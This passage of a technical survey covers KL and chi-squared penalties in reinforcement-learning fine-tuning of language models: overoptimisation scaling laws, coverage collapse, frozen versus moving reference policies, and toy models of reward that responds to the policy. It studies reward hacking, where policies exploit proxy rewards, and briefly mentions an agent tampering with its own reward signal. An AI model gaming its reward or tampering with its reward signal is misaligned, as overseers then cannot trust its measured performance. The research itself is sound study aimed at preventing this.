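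The researchers chose the best weight for each method using the true reward, which a designer would not have. Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities, so their algorithm trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and derives the divergence from its output.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this discriminator had received too little training, so policies still reached states that the reference never visited. Training it longer greatly reduced such visits. They also derived the exact worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation:

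rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²).

In the earlier example, this guarantees a gain of 0.6 instead of 0.33 at χ² = 1, and limits the loss to 0.79 instead of 1 at χ² = 4. Policies trained on this objective had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. But the designer has to supply r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They also leave runs that reached states unknown to the reference out of their worst-case scores, and report separately how often that happened.

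Chi-squared penalties can also be used when a policy learns from fixed preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, usually with an implicit KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to the comparisons. Changing one line of DPO gives a chi-squared version. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the learned policy is compared with, rather than every policy it might learn. This evidence is mainly theoretical, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot result comes from an experiment with new samples from the policy. Neither shows that chi-squared penalties have a large practical advantage over KL for chatbots.

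### Choosing the weight

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and smaller models trained on its judgements supplied the reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score followed

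R = d (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, then falls, and returns to its starting level once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores peaked later and higher.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the policy earned more measured reward at a given divergence but no more true reward. Much like early stopping, the penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve. If the weight is too low, the policy can pass the peak in true reward, which can't be located from the measured reward. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings, and it comes from a single set-up with GPT-3 models.

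Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on quality, so that answers with the largest errors also tended to be bad. This would explain why true reward fell despite the theorem on light-tailed errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the results. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

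How much divergence is useful also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a KL limit of K nats, and a fraction p of all answers relevant to any one prompt, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

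σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

Increasing the divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats, where M is the number of comparisons, cannot raise this ceiling. If p is 1 per cent, that threshold is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. When M is large, doubling it raises the threshold by only about 0.7 nats.

To test the formula, researchers trained reward models on M judgements from a 70-billion-parameter model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from up to 8,192 samples, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any sample size. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak and a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

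Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers without training a policy. Even choosing the best of 8,192 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 8 nats, whereas the policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments on iterated training moved 200 nats or more. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection to reach the same reward, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other.

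### How much harm a small divergence allows

A limit on divergence controls how much more likely an event can become, but not how bad the event is. With a limit of 0.1 nats, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2 per cent. If the event loses 10 points, the average loss is 0.12, and if it loses a million points, the average loss is about 12,000. Large limits give little protection even against common failures, since a policy with a limit of K nats can do something every time that the reference policy does with probability e⁻ᴷ.

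A designer needs to know something about the true reward to turn a limit on divergence into a limit on lost reward. If the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, Kwa and colleagues' results imply that a small enough KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The theorems on correlated rewards require a known correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and a policy that stays within the reference policy's support.

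These results also assume that the true reward function stays fixed, as do the scaling laws, whose simulated human raters never change their standards. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to a reward model that engineers retrain k times during optimisation, which adds bd ln k to the final score, but only if a and b stay constant. The utility function in Cohen and colleagues' theorem can depend on the entire history, so the theorem also covers an agent that tampers with its own reward signal, but that function is fixed too.

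Reflexive feedback adds a further possible loss. Suppose the transitions between states stay the same, but deploying a policy lowers the true reward of each action by up to δ. Any guarantee based on the old reward function then weakens by up to δ. If the environment responds smoothly, a tight KL limit helps here as well. Let L be the largest drop that a complete change of behaviour could cause, and suppose smaller changes cause proportionally smaller drops. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives

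δ ≤ L √(KL/2),

where the KL divergence compares the behaviour that the environment responds to. At 0.02 nats, δ is at most a tenth of L. Above 2 nats the inequality adds nothing, because the right-hand side exceeds L. It also gives no protection at any divergence if the environment can switch abruptly, as the sharpest followers nearly did in Mandal and colleagues' gridworld.

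## Should the reference policy stay frozen or move?

The guarantees in the last section are based on distance from a frozen reference policy, but limiting that distance also limits improvement. Suppose the reference solves a maths problem once in 1,000 attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. By the formula for the best penalised policy, β = 1 raises the success rate only to 2.7 in 1,000. Reaching 99 per cent requires β to be about 0.087 or less, and a penalty that weak also allows many harmful changes.

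Moving the reference removes this limit. If the reward function stays fixed, both theory and experiments on language models support moving it, though few of the experiments isolate its effect. If the reward function responds to the policy, a moving reference can damp oscillation but can't stop the policy from drifting.

### Too weak or too strong

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of reference and the strength of the KL penalty affect training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, peaked around step 140 and then fell, although the training reward kept rising. They then returned to the best version, made it the reference, and resumed training with different values of β, the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty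 only delayed the decline. With β = 1, the score held steady but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

They blame the direction of the divergence. KL(π ‖ π_ref) penalises giving answers that the reference rarely gives, but only slightly penalises abandoning answers that the reference often gives. If the reference uses two solution methods equally often and the policy keeps only one, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.07 points at β = 0.1. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), would be infinite. In their measurements, raising β reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) much more than KL(π_ref ‖ π).

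This explanation fits the main runs less well because they put the k₃ estimator in the loss. Its gradient follows the reversed divergence token by token, so it does penalise abandoned tokens. But the researchers saw the same pattern with k₂, which gives the correct gradient for KL(π ‖ π_ref).

### How training can make the best answer rarer

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur even with exact gradients and a perfect reward. It defines *coverage* as the average number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal answer. A policy that gives an optimal answer one time in six has a coverage of 6, and lower is better.

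Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each answer. Gradient ascent then changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

π(y) [ r(y) − J ],

where J is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly above average can therefore gain more than a rare answer that is far above it. For example:

| Answer | Reward | Probability now | After one gradient step of size 1 |
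|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 9.7% |
| B | 0.9 | 70% | 74.1% |
| C | 0 | 20% | 16.2% |

The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76 while the best answer becomes rarer. With small steps, A falls to about 6 per cent, then recovers because B stops gaining once C has almost disappeared.

The loss can be far greater in other problems. For any target error ε up to 1/64, Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base policy with a coverage of at most 6. Sampling from this policy before training would find an optimal answer in about six attempts. But before gradient ascent gets within ε of the best possible reward and stays there, the coverage grows to roughly e^(c/√ε), where c is a constant. They call this *coverage collapse*. Dividing ε by four squares the coverage, for example from 1,000 to a million. The number of training steps grows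 at least in proportion to the coverage, because the gradient for an answer shrinks with its probability.

A KL penalty to the base policy doesn't prevent this. To let the policy come within ε of the best reward, β must be of the same order as ε. With β = 0.01, an answer whose probability has fallen to a thousandth of its reference value gains only 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 0.07 points, from the penalty. The gradient multiplies this small advantage by the answer's tiny probability.

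The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that they are common. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect coverage collapse to occur in practice too, because their construction is simple, but they did not measure it in a language model.

### What a reset changes

Their remedy combines a strong penalty with a moving reference:

1. Make the current policy the reference.
2. Train with a strong KL penalty until the policy is close to the best penalised policy.
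3. Return to step 1.

Each round is easier to solve because its target is close to the starting point. If every round is solved exactly, the best answer's probability never falls. In the example above, one exact round at β = 1 raises A's probability from 10 to 12.4 per cent.

After t exact rounds, the average reward is at most β ln(C)/t below the best possible, where C is the base policy's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, about 180 rounds guarantee an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training solves each round only approximately, and the theorem then requires 249 rounds, each ending within about 6 billionths of a nat of its target. If training meets that condition, every policy along the way gives the best answers at least half as often as the base policy does, for at least 80 per cent of prompts.

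That tolerance is far stricter than current practice, where the inner loop is commonly one to four gradient steps. It is a sufficient condition, so looser training may also work. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO meet it in a number of gradient steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³, but only for policies with fixed features and rewards that are linear in those features. They also treat each answer as a single action and leave tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work.

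The reward function r must stay fixed across rounds. Each round multiplies the policy by the same factor, exp(r/β), so improvements accumulate. If deployment changed r between rounds, a later round could favour different answers, and neither convergence nor the protection of coverage would be guaranteed.

### Hard resets in a long training run

Engineers were resetting reference policies before this theory appeared. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic and following instructions. The team used GRPO with some of DAPO's changes and a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past gradients.

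The first reset gives the clearest evidence. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. A second run started with a reset and otherwise the same settings, and its validation scores kept improving. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, and the team reports no run that changed only one. Two later resets coincided with an increase from 16 to 32 samples per problem. The finished model improved on its starting point by about 15 per cent in maths and 14 per cent in coding, but the reported runs don't show how much of that came from moving the reference.

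The team introduced resets because the KL term sometimes came to dominate the loss. This is surprising at β = 0.0001, where a divergence of 100 nats would subtract only 0.01 from the reward. The k₃ estimator may explain it. If the policy samples a token that it makes 10,000 times less likely than the reference does, k₃ is about 9,990 and the penalty on that token is about 1.

### A reference that follows slowly

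*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) updates the reference with an exponential moving average, as many algorithms do for a target network. Each update moves the reference's weights a small fraction τ of the way to the policy's. This needs no extra memory, since training with a KL penalty already stores a reference.

Their analysis follows the lag d, the policy's weights minus the reference's. If the reward gradient g stays constant and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic, with curvature λ in the direction of interest, then

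d_next = (1 − τ − αβλ) d + αg,

where α is the learning rate. The lag settles when αβλ is below 2 − τ. Above that, the penalty overcorrects by more each time and the lag grows.

A settled lag doesn't mean that the policy has stopped. Solving for the constant lag shows that the weights keep moving by

αg × τ/(τ + αβλ)

at every step. With τ and αβλ both at 0.01, the penalty halves the policy's speed. With a frozen reference, τ is zero and the policy eventually stops.

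Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine. With GRPO, it averaged 31.2 per cent over seven sets of questions, and the moving reference raised this to 34.8 per cent. The average rose to 42.3 per cent when they also computed the KL penalty more precisely, by calculating the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and sampling only the rest. The moving reference therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain. On maths, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six test sets from 50.3 to 52.8 per cent.

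In the comparison of averaging rates, which used the more precise penalty, τ = 0.01 worked best and beat a frozen reference. The update ran every ten training steps, so the reference would take about 690 steps to cover half the distance to a stationary policy.

A moving reference doesn't guarantee good results. WARP, an earlier algorithm that also uses one, averaged only 10.6 per cent on the search task. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its sequence-level penalty, which penalises each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. In Shah and colleagues' maths experiments, however, a penalty in the reward usually worked better than one in the loss. WARP is a separate algorithm, so its low score doesn't settle which form of penalty is better.

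### Anchoring with answers instead of a penalty

Huang, Wu and colleagues found that no fixed penalty worked well, so they removed the penalty but kept the reference policy. Their method, ARMOR, adds one answer from the reference policy to each group of sampled answers, provided that answer is correct. It trains the mixture απ + (1 − α)π_ref, where α is the policy's share, instead of the policy π alone.

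The mixture changes how far clipping lets a probability rise. Suppose α = 0.9, the clipping limit is 20 per cent, and the policy gives a correct token a probability of 1 per cent while the reference gives it 50 per cent. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2 per cent. ARMOR raises that limit to 2.3 per cent, so the policy can recover a forgotten solution faster.

ARMOR started from the best DAPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised its AIME 2024 score from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent in 200 more steps. The researchers used that same score to choose which versions to report, which inflates the result. On AIME 2025, which they did not use for the choice, the score rose from 15.2 to 18.1 per cent, and for Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 28.1 to 34.5 per cent.

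ARMOR also provides the most direct comparison of frozen and moving references. Runs that reset the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps all reached higher accuracy than a run that never reset it, and all four beat DAPO. The researchers chose the reset schedule by hand. These results support moving an anchor that supplies training answers, but may not carry over to a KL penalty. The quality of the anchor also mattered. When ARMOR started from a version that had already deteriorated, it recovered but peaked lower.

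Zhang and colleagues update their reference policy periodically and report scores up to 6 percentage points above DAPO's on AIME problems. Their method also changes the gradient and the clipping rule, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of updating the reference.

### Doing without the penalty

Many developers now use no KL penalty when a program can check the answers. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so there is less to protect against. He reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version uses β = 0.

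Lambert also thinks that distance from the initial model has become the wrong thing to control. In long tasks with tools, the more urgent problem is that the policy in training moves away from the policy that generated the data. TMax had no instability of this kind in tasks with fewer than five turns, but the instability grew worse beyond ten. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which the two policies differ too much. Training on a model's own samples also tends to find solutions close to the original policy, even without a penalty for moving away from it.

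The case for keeping some penalty depends partly on the starting model. Liu, Diao and colleagues say that the argument for removing it often applies to base models, which change a great deal as they learn to reason. Their own model could already reason coherently. Without a penalty, the variety of its outputs fell sharply early in training. Setting β = 0.0001 reduced this drop, as did other methods, including a higher upper clipping limit. Zhang and Ba found they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights.

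Verifiable rewards don't entirely remove the danger. In Huang, Wu and colleagues' runs, performance on new problems fell as the training reward rose, even though a program checked every answer. The policy had apparently learned patterns that worked only on the training problems.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reference. Kimi's method fits the log ratio between the new and previous policies to the rewards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that this keeps the new policy close to the previous one, so they classify it as training with an implicit reference reset. A method can therefore limit how far the policy moves in each step without a separate reference policy, but this does not limit total drift.

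### Resets when the reward responds to the policy

The two-action example can show what a reset does under reflexive feedback. As before, the policy plays action A with probability θ, and k measures how strongly the rewards respond to use. With a frozen uniform reference, the next log-odds of A equal the reward gap divided by β. If each round makes the deployed policy the new reference, the gap adds to the current log-odds instead:

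ln( θ_next / (1 − θ_next) ) = ln( θ / (1 − θ) ) + (r_A − r_B)/β.

When use lowers an action's reward, the gap is k(1 − 2θ), and each round multiplies a small distance from the even split by 1 − k/(2β). Retraining settles when β is above k/4, half the threshold for a frozen reference. At k/β = 3, a frozen reference makes the policy alternate between about 0.07 and 0.93, while resets give

0.90 → 0.45 → 0.53 → 0.49 → 0.51 → …

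Resets also remove the bias of a poor reference. With k = β = 1, the frozen reference that played A 90 per cent of the time held the policy at 82 per cent. If the same reference resets every round, the policy falls from 90 per cent to 80, 69 and then 60, and approaches the best policy, an even split.

When use raises an action's reward, resets have the opposite effect on stability. The multiplier becomes 1 + k/(2β), which is above 1 for every β, so the even split is never stable. The policy drifts to whichever action was slightly more likely at the start. If θ starts at 0.51, it passes 0.99 after 13 rounds when β = k and after about 112 when β = 10k. A frozen uniform reference would have brought the policy back to the even split for either value of β.

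| Effect of use on reward | Frozen uniform reference | Reference reset every round |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | settles at the even split if β is above k/2 | settles at the even split if β is above k/4 |
| Raises it | settles at the even split if β is above k/2 | drifts to a single action at every β |

Measuring each step alone would not reveal this drift. At β = 10k, no round moves the policy by more than about 0.0003 nats, and all 112 steps add up to less than 0.04 nats, but the final policy is 0.62 nats from where it started. KL divergence grows with roughly the square of a small change, so many small steps can take the policy far from its starting point even though their divergences add up to little.

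Making the reference a slow average of the policy doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the reference's log-odds move a fraction τ of the way to the policy's each round. When using an action lowers its reward, the threshold is k(2 − τ)/4. At τ = 0.01, this is almost the same as for a frozen reference, so slow averaging adds little damping. When using an action raises its reward, the even split is unstable for any τ above zero. At β = k and τ = 0.01, a small deviation eventually grows by about 1 per cent per round.

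A designer could penalise distance from both a frozen reference and the latest policy, as magnetic mirror descent does in games. When using an action raises its reward, the even split is then stable only if the weight on the frozen-reference penalty exceeds k/2. Penalising distance from the latest policy slows the drift away from the even split but cannot prevent it, however large the weight.

These results are arithmetic on a toy problem with exact optimisation and an environment that responds fully each round. The language-model experiments in this section all used fixed reward functions, so they don't test these results. Some findings from earlier sections do fit them. *GARIP* found that moving anchors helped only in games where ordinary self-play cycled, which resembles the case where use lowers the reward. A theorem by He and colleagues on majority voting, where the penalty is relative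 to the current policy, predicts the same drift to a single answer as the case where use raises the reward.

Wolf and colleagues' iterated training is closer to a direct experiment because the reward model changed between rounds. However, their resets also changed the starting policy, and their KL penalty was very weak.
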